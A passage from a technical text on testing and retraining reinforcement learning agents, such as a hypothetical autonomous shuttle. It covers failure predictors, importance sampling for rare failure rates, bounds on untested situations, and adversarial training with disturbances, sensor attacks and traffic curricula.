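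Littlewood and Strigini raised this difficulty for ordinary software. A repair can introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much harm a bad repair can do. They thought the only way to gain confidence in a repair was to run the program for a long time without the repair causing a failure. A programmer who changes ten lines can often say which functions use them. The effects of training a network on cyclists are harder to trace, because the training adjusts weights that the network also uses to brake on wet roads. The versions of the humanoid agent that Uesato and colleagues saved during training did not become steadily more reliable, which is a reason to doubt that a later policy is at least as safe as an earlier one.

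Designers who are only partly confident in the "no worse" argument can carry over only part of the old policy's evidence. Suppose they are 95% sure that the old policy met the target and 90% sure that retraining did no damage. If they give the old policy's hours no weight in the remaining 10% of cases, they can be only about 86% sure that the new policy meets the target. Zhao and colleagues treat a thoroughly retrained system as having a new failure rate, and let assessors state what they can justify about how it relates to the old one. Salako and Muhammad mention later work by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues that derives safety claims for a changed vehicle from its earlier operation, assuming that the change was an improvement. For a retrained agent, that assumption itself needs evidence.

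Designers who retrain after every failed test and stop at the first pass give themselves many chances to pass by luck. A policy that fails at exactly the target rate passes the 30-million-hour test 5% of the time. Among ten such policies, there is a 40% chance that at least one passes. The designers would have to count the failed attempts when they present the successful one.

Successful training also makes the next round harder to judge. After two rounds that each cut the collision rate twentyfold, the shuttle fleet would have a collision about once every 22 months, so ordinary driving would reveal little about whether a third round had helped. Testing dangerous situations more often than they occur can shorten the wait, and Xu, Huang and colleagues (2021) propose a method for this in *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling*. With any method, the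 designers eventually have to stop training and collect the final evidence on the policy they intend to put into service.

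## Searching for failures and estimating rare failure rates

Most runs in random testing cover situations that any competent agent handles. If testers knew where the shuttle's agent was likely to fail, they could test it there and see far more failures for the same effort. A single failure proves that the agent can fail and can be used in adversarial training. To estimate the failure rate, testers must correct for having chosen dangerous situations on purpose. Uesato and colleagues searched for failures and estimated failure rates using a failure predictor, a model that estimates how likely the agent is to fail from a given starting situation.

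### Learning where the agent fails

Let f\*(x) be the true probability that the agent fails from situation x, and f(x) the predictor's estimate of it. Evaluating f(x) takes almost no compute, while finding out what the agent does requires running a whole episode. Testers can therefore screen thousands of situations for every one they run.

The predictor learns from examples of failure, but a good agent rarely fails. Collecting enough falls from the final humanoid agent would have taken far more episodes than its whole training. Uesato and colleagues instead used existing training episodes from earlier versions of the same agent, which failed much more often. They discarded the beginning of training, when failures were very frequent, and used the last 150,000 driving episodes and the last 200,000 humanoid episodes. They also gave the predictor the stage of training and the amount of random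 noise in the agent's actions, so that it could distinguish hard situations from unskilled agents.

Training a failure predictor on earlier versions of an agent works if weak and strong versions have trouble with the same situations. Suppose the probability of failure in situation x is f\*(x) = g(x) × h, where g(x) is the difficulty of the situation and h is how error-prone the version is. An early version that fails a thousand times as often as the final one then provides a thousand times as many examples for learning g. The predictor may get h badly wrong for the final agent, but this does little harm because search and rate estimation both depend on how situations compare. The method does not work if the final agent fails in ways that its earlier versions did not.

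Reusing training data also avoids a problem that *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2026) describes for engineering simulations. Teams that first fit a predictor and then estimate the failure rate usually cannot reuse the computationally intensive runs from the first stage in the second, and most of those runs are not failures anyway.

Uesato and colleagues drew 1,000 racetracks, or 10,000 humanoid poses, from the ordinary distribution and ran the agent on the one with the highest score. If it didn't fail, they drew a new batch. Running the agent repeatedly from the single situation with the highest f\* would be the fastest search if the predictor were perfect, but they drew new batches because an imperfect predictor may give its highest score to the wrong situation.

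With the predictor, the median driving agent hit a wall after 5 episodes instead of 1,000, and the median humanoid agent fell after 33 instead of 110,000. Finding a fall took six minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor, instead of 77 hours.

A simpler search reruns the agent from the situations in which it failed during training, most recent first. On the humanoid, this search needed a median of 10,000 episodes to find a failure, far fewer than random testing, although for one agent it found none. On the driving agent, it found no failures. Fewer than 20 of the tracks that had caused crashes in training could occur in the test, and the final agent got round all of them, which gives an idea of what its hand-made adversarial training had achieved. The predictor still led to a crash within about five episodes, so an agent that passes every situation it once failed can have other failures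 that are easy to find.

### Correcting for the choice of situations

Importance sampling turns such deliberately unfair tests into an estimate of the failure rate p. Let p_X(x) be the probability of situation x in ordinary operation and q(x) its probability in the test. The testers run n episodes from situations drawn according to q and record c = 1 for a failure and c = 0 otherwise. They multiply each result by a weight, W(x) = p_X(x)/q(x), and take the average:

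p̂ = (1/n) × Σ W(xₜ) cₜ

If the test includes a situation a hundred times as often as real use does, each failure there counts for a hundredth.

The estimate is unbiased, which means that its average over many repetitions of the test is exactly p. The expected contribution of one test episode is

Σ q(x) × [p_X(x)/q(x)] × f\*(x) = Σ p_X(x) f\*(x) = p

where the sums run over all situations. The test distribution q cancels out, so the estimate is unbiased even if the predictor is poor. The only condition is that q must be above zero wherever a failure can occur.

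The choice of q affects the variance of the estimates, which depends on the sum of p_X(x)² f\*(x)/q(x). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this sum is smallest when q(x) is proportional to p_X(x) × √f\*(x). If two situations are equally common, and the agent always fails in one but fails 1% of the time in the other, the best q samples the second a tenth as often as the first. Sampling in proportion to the failure rate would include the second only a hundredth as often, but it needs more runs than that because its outcome varies more from run to run.

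In practice, the testers draw a situation from ordinary operation and keep it with probability √f(x), otherwise discarding it without running the agent. The estimate becomes

p̂ = Z × (average of c/√f(x) over the episodes run)

where Z is the average of √f(x) over a large number of ordinary situations. Computing Z takes no episodes at all.

Uesato and colleagues measured how many episodes random testing and the predictor-based method each needed to estimate the true failure rate to within a factor of 3, 95% of the time. For the shuttle, that range would be 2 to 18 failures per 10,000 hours. For the driving agent, random testing needed 11,000 episodes and the predictor-based method needed 750, 14 times fewer. For the humanoid, random testing needed 510,000 and the predictor-based method needed 15,000, 34 times fewer. Random testing had left 36 of the 50 humanoid versions tied, but the predictor-based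 method picked a version over three times as reliable as the one random testing would be expected to pick.

These savings are much smaller than those from searching for failures, because a search can find the same kind of weakness each time, while a rate estimate has to include every kind of failure in known proportion. Even if the 34-fold saving applied to the shuttle's 30 million hours of testing, about 880,000 hours would remain, or nearly two and a half years for the fleet.

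### Disturbances during the episode

The method above chooses only how an episode begins. Much of what endangers the shuttle happens later, when a car brakes or a sensor misjudges a distance. Xu and colleagues let an adversary influence the environment at every step, and used a weight at each step to correct for that influence. They tested the method in a small grid world where an agent had to reach its destination without getting stuck or entering moving lava. The agent failed about 4 times in 1,000. The estimate settled after 552 episodes on average, compared with 19,306 for random testing.

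Adaptive stress testing also acts at every step, but only to find failures. The tester uses reinforcement learning to train an adversary to cause a collision through disturbances that are as likely as possible. The adversary loses reward for unlikely disturbances and for episodes without a collision, and the penalty for a missed collision is larger the further apart the vehicles stayed. Because this penalty depends on distance, the adversary can improve before it has caused any collision. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (Corso, Kim and colleagues, 2022) points out the drawback that such a search may settle on one kind of failure and miss the rest.

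In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) applied the method to the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck. In simulation, a car cut in ahead of the truck while noise distorted the truck's estimate of the car's position. Random noise caused no collisions in 2,000 episodes, which took 26 hours. The trained adversary caused collisions in 94.6% of 300 episodes, but these collisions were largely similar.

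Warner and colleagues compared it with a diffusion model, a network that learns to generate new examples resembling those it trained on. They repeatedly retrained the diffusion model on the noise sequences that brought the vehicles closest together. The diffusion model caused only nine collisions in 300 episodes, but they were more varied, and the noise behind them was about as likely as the noise in random testing. In four of the nine, the truck could not have braked hard enough to avoid the car. The other five pointed to mistakes by the planner.

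The adversary's 94.6% is an attack success rate, and the random test shows only that the failure rate is probably below 0.15% under the assumed noise, so none of these percentages is a failure rate. For the noise, the researchers used a limit set by a safety specification instead of measurements from real sensors.

Multilevel splitting estimates a failure rate by reaching the failure in stages. Testers could run the shuttle's agent in a simulator, keep the episodes in which the gap to another road user falls below two metres, and continue several copies of each from that point with fresh random events. They would then keep the copies in which the gap falls below one metre, and repeat the process with smaller gaps until they reach a collision. If one run in ten gets from each stage to the next, five stages are enough to estimate a failure probability of 1 in 100,000. The method needs a measure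 of how close the agent is to failing, so it has few early stages to use when a person appears suddenly from behind a van.

Bridge sampling also moves in stages from ordinary operation to failure, but it estimates the ratio between the probabilities of neighbouring stages using samples from both. *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2020) adds neural networks to this method and claims provable statistical and computational efficiency. The paper proposes, as future work, using the same sampling to repair reinforcement learning agents automatically.

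Long episodes make importance sampling difficult because the weights of the individual steps multiply. If an adversary doubles the probability of its chosen event at each of 60 steps, the episode's weight is about 1 in 10¹⁸. Feng and colleagues introduced dense reinforcement learning for vehicle testing in *Nature* in 2023. It deletes the many steps at which nothing dangerous can happen from the training data and joins up the remaining ones, so that a crash affects what the adversary learns about the decisions leading up to it.

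Yang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, used a version of this to test simulated vehicles during overtaking. The surrounding traffic behaved normally except at critical moments, when the test made dangerous manoeuvres more likely. The researchers identified these moments using three surrogate models, simple stand-ins for the vehicle with normal, aggressive and cautious driving styles. Dense reinforcement learning then adjusted the mix of models to suit the vehicle under test.

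The table gives the number of tests needed for an estimate with a margin of error of about 30%.

| Vehicle under test | Ordinary traffic | Three surrogates, equal mix | Three surrogates, adjusted mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard driving formula | 123 million | 4.5 million | 2.8 million |
| Same formula, recalibrated | 70 million | 1.9 million | 1.5 million |
| Reinforcement learning agent | 157 million | 5.7 million | 3.7 million |

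The adjusted mix reduced the number of tests by a factor of 43 to 46. Most of that gain came from concentrating on critical moments, since the equal mix already reduced the number by a factor of 27 to 36. But the adjusted mix still required millions of tests, which is practical only in a simulator.

### Failures that the search misses

Let situation A be the wet roads behind 90 of every 100 shuttle collisions. It occurs in one episode in 10,000, and the agent fails in 9% of those episodes. Suppose the other ten collisions, including those with cyclists at dusk, share a cause: someone comes out from behind a parked vehicle in poor light, and the agent recognises them too late to stop. Call this situation B. It occurs in one episode in a million, and the agent always fails. The failure rate is then

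p = 0.09/10,000 + 1/1,000,000 = 10 in a million

or one failure in 100,000 episodes, as before.

A failure predictor trained on earlier versions of the agent could easily overlook B. Earlier versions fail more often in a given situation, but the situation doesn't occur more often. In 300,000 training episodes, about as many as the humanoid had, A would occur about 30 times, while B would have only a 26% chance of occurring at all.

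Suppose the predictor is exactly right about A but gives B the same score as ordinary driving, 1 in 10 billion. Sampling by the square root of the score produces the following test.

| Situation | Share of ordinary episodes | True chance of failure | Predicted chance of failure | Share of test episodes | Weight of one failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in 10,000 | 9% | 9% | 75% | 1/7,500 |
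| B | 1 in a million | 100% | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 4 million | 4 |
| Everything else | almost all | 0 | 1 in 10 billion | 25% | 4 |

In 10,000 test episodes, the testers see about 675 failures, all in A, and estimate a failure rate of 9 in a million. The true rate is 10 in a million, which falls outside the usual 95% confidence interval of about 8.3 to 9.7 in a million.

The estimator is still unbiased, because q is above zero for B. About one test in 400 includes B, and that single failure, with its weight of 4, raises the estimate to about 409 in a million. The estimates average 10 in a million over all possible tests, but the testers run only one test, and its estimate will almost certainly be 9.

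The missing tenth hardly matters now, because the agent's failure rate is 6,000 times its target, but it will matter a great deal if training removes A and leaves B.

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which concerns failures of language models, calls this problem under-coverage and describes how it can make the weights extremely large or the estimator collapse. Testers waste some runs when the predictor rates harmless situations as dangerous, but they will probably underestimate the failure rate if it misses dangerous ones.

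Uesato and colleagues had some protection against this. Predictors trained on weaker agents tend to overestimate the danger, and their humanoid predictor also gave higher scores to poses unlike any in its training data. Higher scores for unfamiliar situations would help with B only if the predictor could distinguish a street with a hidden cyclist from an ordinary one. The researchers could also check their estimates against 20 million random episodes on the humanoid and 5 million on the driving task. A team that could run enough random episodes to check the shuttle's rate would have little need for importance sampling.

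Corso and colleagues produced the same error with a simulated pendulum that could fall left or right, and did so in about 2 of every 100,000 episodes. When their sampling method could concentrate on only one kind of disturbance, it usually found only one direction of fall and estimated about half the true rate. Ten repetitions gave almost the same wrong answer, so agreement between repeated tests does not show that they have found every kind of failure. With two sampling distributions, each could specialise in one direction, and the average error fell to 4%. But the researchers knew that there were two directions, and their methods failed in early trials with many disturbance variables.

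Yang and colleagues' traffic tests went wrong for a similar reason when they used only the cautious surrogate. The tests rarely staged situations that the surrogate would have handled safely but the actual vehicle would not, so the estimate never reached the true crash rate.

*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2021) proves that the usual checks can miss this kind of underestimate. The proof uses a single disturbance that follows a standard bell curve and causes a failure if it is too high or too low. Suppose the limits are 4 and −3, and the testers know only about the upper one. They centre their tests on 4 and get a precise estimate of 3 failures in 100,000. The true rate is 138 in 100,000, because failures at the lower limit are over 40 times as common in service as failures at the upper one. In the tests, a failure at the lower limit would occur about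 once in 800 billion runs.

### Keeping some random tests

One precaution is to draw some of the test cases from ordinary operation, which statisticians call defensive importance sampling. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) does this when estimating how often language models make rare errors. In *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, He, Tian and colleagues (2026) likewise give every candidate scenario some chance of being selected as training data for robots. They warn that reweighting cannot supply scenarios that were never selected.

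If half of the shuttle's test episodes came from ordinary driving, no weight could exceed 2, and a single unexpected failure would distort the estimate less. But a test of 10,000 episodes would still have only a 0.5% chance of including B. Corso and colleagues tried this precaution on their pendulum and found no improvement, probably in part because the ordinary disturbances never caused a fall.

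The shuttle's designers need 3 million random episodes, or 50,000 hours, for a 95% chance of encountering B at least once. Their fleet could drive those hours in 50 days, so random testing could feasibly find a blind spot as large as B. A blind spot that alone caused failures at the target rate would take 30 million hours to rule out, the same as with random testing alone. Importance sampling can greatly reduce the testing needed to measure known kinds of failure, but it doesn't by itself reduce the testing needed to rule out unknown ones.

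### Bounds that count untested situations as failures

To rule out unknown failures with less testing, the designers need an assumption about where failures can occur. Arief and colleagues' Deep-PrAE method assumes that an agent that fails in one situation also fails in every situation that is more extreme in all respects. Under this assumption, an agent that handles a situation also handles all milder ones. For example, a shuttle that stops in time at 25 kilometres an hour in heavy rain should also stop in time at 20 in light rain.

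The method starts with a set of runs from any search. It assumes that any situation milder than a successful run is safe, and it counts everything else as a failure, including untested situations. A neural network learns the boundary between the two, and the method shifts the network's threshold until its safe region contains only situations that the assumption guarantees to be safe. The resulting failure region may include many harmless situations but never misses a real failure, so its probability is an upper bound on the failure probability p.

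Calculating that probability is again a rare-event problem, but the failure region is known this time because the network defines it. An optimisation program finds the most likely point in each part of the region, and importance sampling draws samples around all of these points. This stage needs no further runs of the agent. If the network is poor, the bound is too high but still valid, apart from a small sampling error that the testers can control.

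Arief and colleagues compared the methods on an artificial problem with two separate failure points. The simplest form of the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly moves sampling towards the worst results so far, found only one of them. Its estimate was about half the true value, although its apparent error was mostly below 5%. Multilevel splitting gave estimates that were 30% to 40% too low. Deep-PrAE's upper and lower bounds always enclosed the true value.

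The researchers also tested a simulated car following another whose driver accelerated and braked at random. Deep-PrAE would need about 1,000 simulation runs and 400 seconds to check whether the crash rate was below 1 in 100 million, while random testing would take 3.7 months. However, the car followed a simple driving formula, and the only uncertainty was a sequence of 15 accelerations. The method also assumes that the random inputs follow bell curves, although the researchers expect they can relax this assumption.

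*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an importance-sampling estimator whose error after a finite number of runs is within a stated bound, with a stated confidence. This guarantee is stronger than unbiasedness, which does not limit the error in any single test.

Deep-PrAE's assumption is plausible for the shuttle in situation A, where more rain, more speed and a shorter gap all make a collision more likely, but it is doubtful in situation B. A cyclist who comes out a second later leaves the agent less time to react, but may also pass safely behind the shuttle. The designers therefore can't infer from the safety of this more extreme case that the earlier one is safe. Arief and colleagues suggested training a network to re-describe such problems so that the assumption holds, but had not done so. Without that, the upper bound is not guaranteed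 to hold for B.

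## Training the agent on its failures: methods and measured reductions

A search for failures gives the shuttle's designers a list of situations that their agent handles badly. How much it helps to train on these situations depends on where they come from, what share of the training they make up, and whether the agent can learn anything from them.

### The training loop

Most versions of adversarial training follow the same procedure:

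1. Train the agent in ordinary situations and then fix its weights.
2. Search for situations or disturbances that make it fail, or train a second network to produce them.
3. Add the results to the ordinary training situations.
4. Resume training, starting from the weights the agent already has.
5. Go back to step 2, because the retrained agent may fail in new ways.

Some methods repeat this loop every few episodes, while others do so only after a long training run. Dagdanov, Durmus and Ure (2022), in *Self-Improving Safety Performance of Reinforcement Learning Based Driving with Black-Box Verification Algorithms*, used the slower form for adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set distance from the one ahead. Four numbers defined each scenario: the starting speeds of the two cars, the gap between them, and the speed at which the car in front would settle. After each round of training,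 a search looked for scenarios with a short time to collision, which is the gap divided by the speed at which it is closing.

The results of each search went into a library, which supplied half of the scenarios for the next round of training. Newer searches supplied more than older ones. With three searches in the library, the oldest would supply a twelfth of all training scenarios, the next a sixth and the newest a quarter. Keeping the old scenarios makes the agent less likely to forget what it has learned. Dagdanov and colleagues report that repeated rounds significantly reduced the number of collisions.

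The designers have to decide what the adversary may change. For the shuttle, an adversary that controls the rain and the car in front can find situation A, the wet roads, but never situation B, in which someone comes out from behind a parked vehicle in poor light. The designers also have to limit the adversary's strength, for instance by capping a force or the error in a sensor reading.

The share of adversarial situations in training matters because ordinary driving produces so few failures. If half of the shuttle's training episodes took place in situation A, the agent would meet A 5,000 times as often as in service. In 10,000 episodes, it would initially have about 450 collisions to learn from, whereas 10,000 ordinary episodes would probably include none. Unlike an estimate of the failure rate, training doesn't have to correct for this imbalance, but without a correction the agent learns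 to do well in the training mix, which differs from the operating distribution.

Finally, the designers need a rule for when to stop training. Research teams usually fix the number of training steps in advance. The shuttle's designers would want to stop when the failure rate is low enough, but they cannot measure that rate from the training episodes because half of them are deliberately dangerous.

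### Disturbing forces

Lee and Lee (2026), in *Taming the Adversary*, re-created robust adversarial reinforcement learning, the 2017 method of Pinto and colleagues, for an agent that balances a pole by moving a cart. A second network, the adversary, pushes the pole sideways at every step of the simulation, with a force up to a fixed limit. The agent and the adversary take turns learning in blocks of ten episodes, and the adversary is no longer needed once training ends.

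An agent trained in this way still maximises an average, which can hide rare disasters. Pan and colleagues published a risk-averse version in 2019. As *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* describes it, several networks each predict the return of an action, and the agent tends to avoid actions on which their predictions vary widely. A simple way to do this is to give each action the score

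average prediction − λ × variance of the predictions

where a larger λ makes the agent more cautious. Suppose three networks predict returns of 79, 80 and 81 for braking, and 60, 95 and 100 for driving on. Driving on has the higher average, 85 compared with 80, but its variance is 317, while that of braking is below 1. With λ = 0.05, driving on scores 69 and braking scores 80, so the agent brakes.

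This works only if the networks' predictions differ in dangerous situations, and they might well all rate a street with a hidden cyclist as safe.

### Altered and missing observations

An adversary that tampers with observations also needs a limit. Let s be the list of true measurements and s̃ the list that the agent receives. The usual rule is that no measurement may be off by more than a fixed amount ε:

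|s̃ᵢ − sᵢ| ≤ ε for every measurement i

*Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) divides the defences into two groups. Attack-driven methods train a second agent, the adversary, to choose the false measurements s̃, and collect training episodes under its attacks. In the most direct version, the adversary chooses a false value for every measurement, which is hard to learn when there are many measurements. A more efficient adversary chooses only a harmful action, such as accelerating into a junction, and a short calculation then finds the false measurements that push the agent towards it. Training a second agent roughly doubles the computation.

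Regularisation methods collect ordinary episodes and add a penalty to the training objective. A common one is

max over permitted s̃ of D(π(·|s), π(·|s̃))

where D measures how much the agent's choice of actions changes when it receives s̃ instead of s. The agent learns to behave almost the same way when its measurements are almost the same. However, this penalty considers each step separately and ignores how errors build up over an episode.

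Andam and colleagues account for that build-up with importance sampling. They take an episode run without an attack and estimate how likely the agent would have been to choose the same action at each step under the worst permitted attack. They divide each of these probabilities by the probability without an attack, then multiply the ratios to get a weight for the episode. They use the weighted returns to estimate how well the agent would do under attack, without running any attacked episodes.

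Both groups of methods often assume an attack at every step, but a brief error at the wrong moment is enough to cause a crash. In *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense*, Wei, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to control the speed of a simulated car during a left turn at a junction. The adversary could attack in only 5 steps of an episode of up to 30 steps. It earned reward only for collisions, so it had to learn when an error was most dangerous. The agent earned reward for speed and lost it for collisions. Because the adversary gained nothing by merely slowing the car down, the game was not zero-sum.

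With so few attacks, most of the training data would be ordinary driving. Wei and colleagues therefore stored attacked and ordinary steps separately and drew half of each training batch from the attacked ones. They also limited how much the agent's actions could change under attack.

A sensor can also fail altogether. In *ADMISSABLE*, Stahlhofen, Hermes and colleagues (2026) removed one measurement for an entire episode, put a zero in its place, and told the agent which one was missing. Every 5,000 steps, they measured the agent's return without each measurement in turn. They then set the probability of removing measurement i in proportion to

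1 / (return without i − lowest possible return)

If an agent had three measurements, its returns were 100, 200 and 400 when each was removed in turn, and the lowest possible return was zero, the adversary would remove them in 57%, 29% and 14% of episodes, respectively. The agent would therefore train most often without the measurement it depended on most.

### Adversarial traffic with a curriculum

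For road vehicles, the adversary can control other traffic. Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *From Attacks to Curricula*, started with 480 nine-second scenes of recorded traffic, kept 98 of them for testing, and changed the path of one nearby vehicle to endanger the agent's car. A network that normally predicts how vehicles will move proposed 32 paths. The adversary then chose the path with the highest value of

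P(path) × P(agent's response to it) × P(collision, given both)

The first factor favours paths that a real driver might take, and the last favours dangerous ones.

Mei and colleagues also used a curriculum, choosing training scenes to suit the agent's current ability. A separate network predicted the agent's chance of getting through each scene. Its inputs included the agent's actions in 149 standard situations, which served as a "fingerprint" of the current policy, and the agent's intended actions at key moments of the scene. The curriculum selected scenes in proportion to their predicted chance of failure, so the agent would practise a scene with a 60% chance of failure twelve times as often as one with a 5% chance.

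This network is a failure predictor like the one Uesato and colleagues used for testing. Its predictions were right about 73% of the time, and 88.5% of the tenth of cases it rated most likely to fail did fail. The researchers updated its predictions every 25,000 steps. The proportion of episodes in which they generated a new attack rose steadily from zero to 90% by halfway through training.

### Why the training becomes unstable

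The adversary may improve faster than the agent, or simply push harder and harder. Lee and Lee note that an adversary rewarded only for the agent's cost, the opposite of reward, can raise that cost by increasing its force, and these large disturbances then dominate the training. Their remedy is to have the adversary maximise a ratio:

(expected total cost to the agent) / (expected total squared force)

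Doubling every push quadruples the denominator, so it benefits the adversary only if the cost more than quadruples. On its own, the ratio would also favour pushes close to zero, because balancing the pole has some cost even without an adversary. The researchers limit this effect by adding a constant to the denominators during training. They do not claim that the method guarantees robustness.

Strong attacks can also leave the agent nothing to learn from, for instance when a walking robot is already falling and every action leads to a similarly poor return. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* proposes reducing the adversary's reward when the robot is in a risky state, such as when its body is too low, so that the adversary gains less from pushing a falling robot. In a test on a running robot, weaker attacks in risky states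 led to higher and steadier returns, while stronger attacks in those states severely destabilised training. However, the agent may then get less practice at recovering from near falls, which could be the practice it needs most to reduce its failure rate.

In traffic, the corresponding problem is a scene in which no driver could avoid a crash. Mei and colleagues warn that such scenes can teach the agent to be excessively cautious. To identify unsolvable scenes, they replaced the agent with a rule-based expert driver. A scene counted as solvable if the expert avoided a collision and completed at least 85% of the route. They then retrained the traffic network to prefer solvable paths. Unsolvable scenes fell from 606 to 20, or from about 4% to 0.1%. The attacks remained dangerous, as the average shortest time to collision stayed at about 0.58 seconds.

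The check removes scenes that are impossible for everyone, but it can leave in scenes that are impossible only for the agent, because the expert knew exactly where every vehicle would go and the agent does not. For example, when a cyclist comes out from behind a van, a driver who knows about the cyclist in advance can sometimes avoid a crash that is unavoidable for an agent that first sees the cyclist two metres away.

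Errors in the agent's predictions are another source of instability. Many training algorithms use two networks, called critics, to predict the return, and rely on the lower prediction to avoid overestimating it. Under attack, the two predictions can diverge. If one critic predicts 100 and the other 60, the algorithm uses 60, even if 80 would be more accurate, and the agent may learn to avoid a good action. The remedy in the same paper is a penalty for large differences between the two predictions.

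The mix of training data can also cause problems. Stahlhofen and colleagues chose the missing measurement at random, with the probabilities described above, because always removing the most important one could make training unstable and lead the agent to forget how to manage without the others. Wei and colleagues trained a version of their agent with attacks at every step, and it collided more often than their main agent even without an attack, which they attribute mainly to a lack of ordinary driving in its training. Andam and colleagues increased the permitted error ε gradually, partly because their importance weights would otherwise become extreme early in training.

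### What the experiments measured

Three of the 2026 papers report how often their agents failed.

| Test | Failure rate of comparison agents | Failure rate after the new training |
|---|---|---|
| Mei and colleagues, recorded traffic | 18.65% without adversarial training, 15.95% with an older form of it | 11.80% |
| Mei and colleagues, adversarial traffic | 40.31% without, 35.77% with the older form | 31.37% |
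| Wei and colleagues, left turn, no attack | 10.83% without adversarial training | 0% |
| Same, weak attack | 56.67% | 3.67% |
| Same, medium attack | 87.00% | 4.40% |
| Same, strong attack | 90.83% | 38.67% |
| Lee and Lee, double pole, force of 4 | 54% to 100% with five other methods | 8% |
| Same, force of 6 | 87% to 100% | 78% |

The test on recorded traffic in the first row comes closest to measuring the failure rate p, because its scenes show what real road users did. Mei and colleagues report a 26% relative reduction in the crash rate, from 15.95% with the older adversarial training to 11.80% with their own. On 98 test scenes, this difference amounts to about four crashes. Their method took 564,274 training steps to bring the crash rate below 16%, and the older one took 950,002. The 16% threshold is only a benchmark for training speed, not a level that would be safe on a road. If the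 scenes were typical of driving, even a crash rate of 11.80% would mean nearly 50 crashes an hour.

The curriculum seems to have contributed most of the improvement. Making the attacks solvable reduced the crash rate only from 15.95% to 14.79%, less than the usual variation between training runs. Selecting scenes by a fixed measure of difficulty or by the agent's past results did no better than selecting them at random. Selecting them with the predictor of the agent's current ability brought the rate down to 11.80%.

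The reductions in the left-turn experiment are much larger. Under a weak attack, the adversarially trained agent's collision rate was a fifteenth of that of an agent trained with the same standard algorithm but without an adversary. It had no collisions in ordinary traffic, but neither did an agent trained without an adversary using another standard algorithm, proximal policy optimisation. The experiment therefore shows that adversarial training helped under attack, but not that it was necessary for safe driving in ordinary traffic. The adversarially trained agent also drove more slowly, at 11 metres per second instead of 13.

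Wei and colleagues state that they reduced the collision rate by at least 22.66%. This figure is in percentage points. Under a strong attack, the collision rate was 61.33% with the best competing method and 38.67% with theirs, a relative reduction of 37%.

Lee and Lee also tested their method on a harder task, with two poles joined end to end. They trained 20 agents with each method, then ran each agent for 50 episodes at every force, using a constant sideways push instead of an adversary. No agent trained with the new method let the poles fall at forces up to 2. To check whether the adversary needed to learn, they also trained agents against random pushes. These agents did better than the other comparison agents at forces up to 2, but at a force of 2 their cost was about four times that of agents trained with the new method. On the easier task with one pole, the new method had no clear advantage,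 and ordinary training gave better results both without a push and under the strongest push.

Both experiments also show that the protection can end abruptly. In the left-turn experiment, raising the permitted error from 0.05 to 0.07 increased the collision rate almost ninefold. The double pole fell in 8% of episodes at a force of 4 and in 78% at a force of 6, beyond the training limit of 5. An agent's failure rate under disturbances of one size is therefore weak evidence of how it will handle slightly larger ones.

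Other papers measured only returns, so the effect of their methods on the failure rate is unknown. The risk-sensitive method above raised the running robot's average return under attack to 300, compared with 258 for the original method of Pinto and colleagues, over five training runs each. Stahlhofen and colleagues also trained each agent five times. Their most complex robot had 105 measurements. Training with measurements missing at random left it with a severe weakness to losing the most important one, which an average over all the measurements could have hidden. Training that concentrated on the most harmful losses gave a better worst-case return on all three of their robots.

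The next table shows the lowest failure rate in each of the three papers that counted failures, and how much testing supports it. Each training run produces a different policy, and only one policy would control a given shuttle, so the last column gives the highest failure rate consistent with a single agent's test record at 95% confidence.

| Paper and test | Lowest failure rate | Test episodes in total | Test episodes per agent | Upper limit for one agent |
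|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mei and colleagues, recorded traffic | 11.80% | 98 scenes for each training run | 98 | about 19% |
| Wei and colleagues, left turn, no attack | 0% | 2,500 | 500 | 0.6% |
| Lee and Lee, double pole, each force up to 2 | 0% | 1,000 | 50 | 6% |

The figure of 2,500 is the stated 500 episodes multiplied by five training runs. The real number may be smaller, because the 3.67% collision rate under a weak attack does not give a whole number of collisions in 2,500 episodes.

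The tests were meant to compare training methods and were large enough for that, but they are far too small to support a claim of high reliability. The lowest upper limit on the failure rate, 0.6%, is about one failure in 170 episodes, while the shuttle is allowed only one in 600 million.

The relative reductions don't close this gap either. If each round of training cut the shuttle's failure rate by 26%, the designers would need 29 rounds to reach the target. None of these experiments shows that such cuts can be repeated on the same agent. Most of them also began with agents that failed in at least a tenth of their episodes, whereas an agent like the shuttle's no longer fails in most of the common ways.

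### The shuttle after repair

The shuttle's designers now apply this loop. They search for failures and find them on the wet roads of situation A. They let the adversary vary the rain, the grip of the road, the shuttle's speed and the distance to the car in front. They discard scenes in which no driver could stop in time, and they set half of the training episodes in A. Suppose the agent then never fails in A again. The failure rate falls from 10 to 1 per million episodes, which is equivalent to 6 per 100,000 hours.

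This is a tenfold reduction, larger than the one Mei and colleagues measured in recorded traffic. The fleet of a hundred shuttles would have a collision about every 17 days instead of every two. But the failure rate is still 600 times the target, because the designers never found B.

More rounds of the same loop would not help, because the adversary can no longer cause a collision on wet roads and the designers have not given it control over people behind parked vehicles. Its attack success rate of zero could be mistaken for a sign that the work is finished. Concentrating on wet roads also reduced the probability that the agent would meet the parked-vehicle case by chance at some point in 300,000 training episodes, from 26% to 14%.

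If the designers think of it, they could let the adversary control pedestrians and cyclists. If not, they could use 50 days of random driving, in which the fleet would have three collisions on average. All of these collisions would now involve someone coming out from behind a parked vehicle, so the pattern would be easier to recognise than when nine out of ten collisions happened on wet roads.

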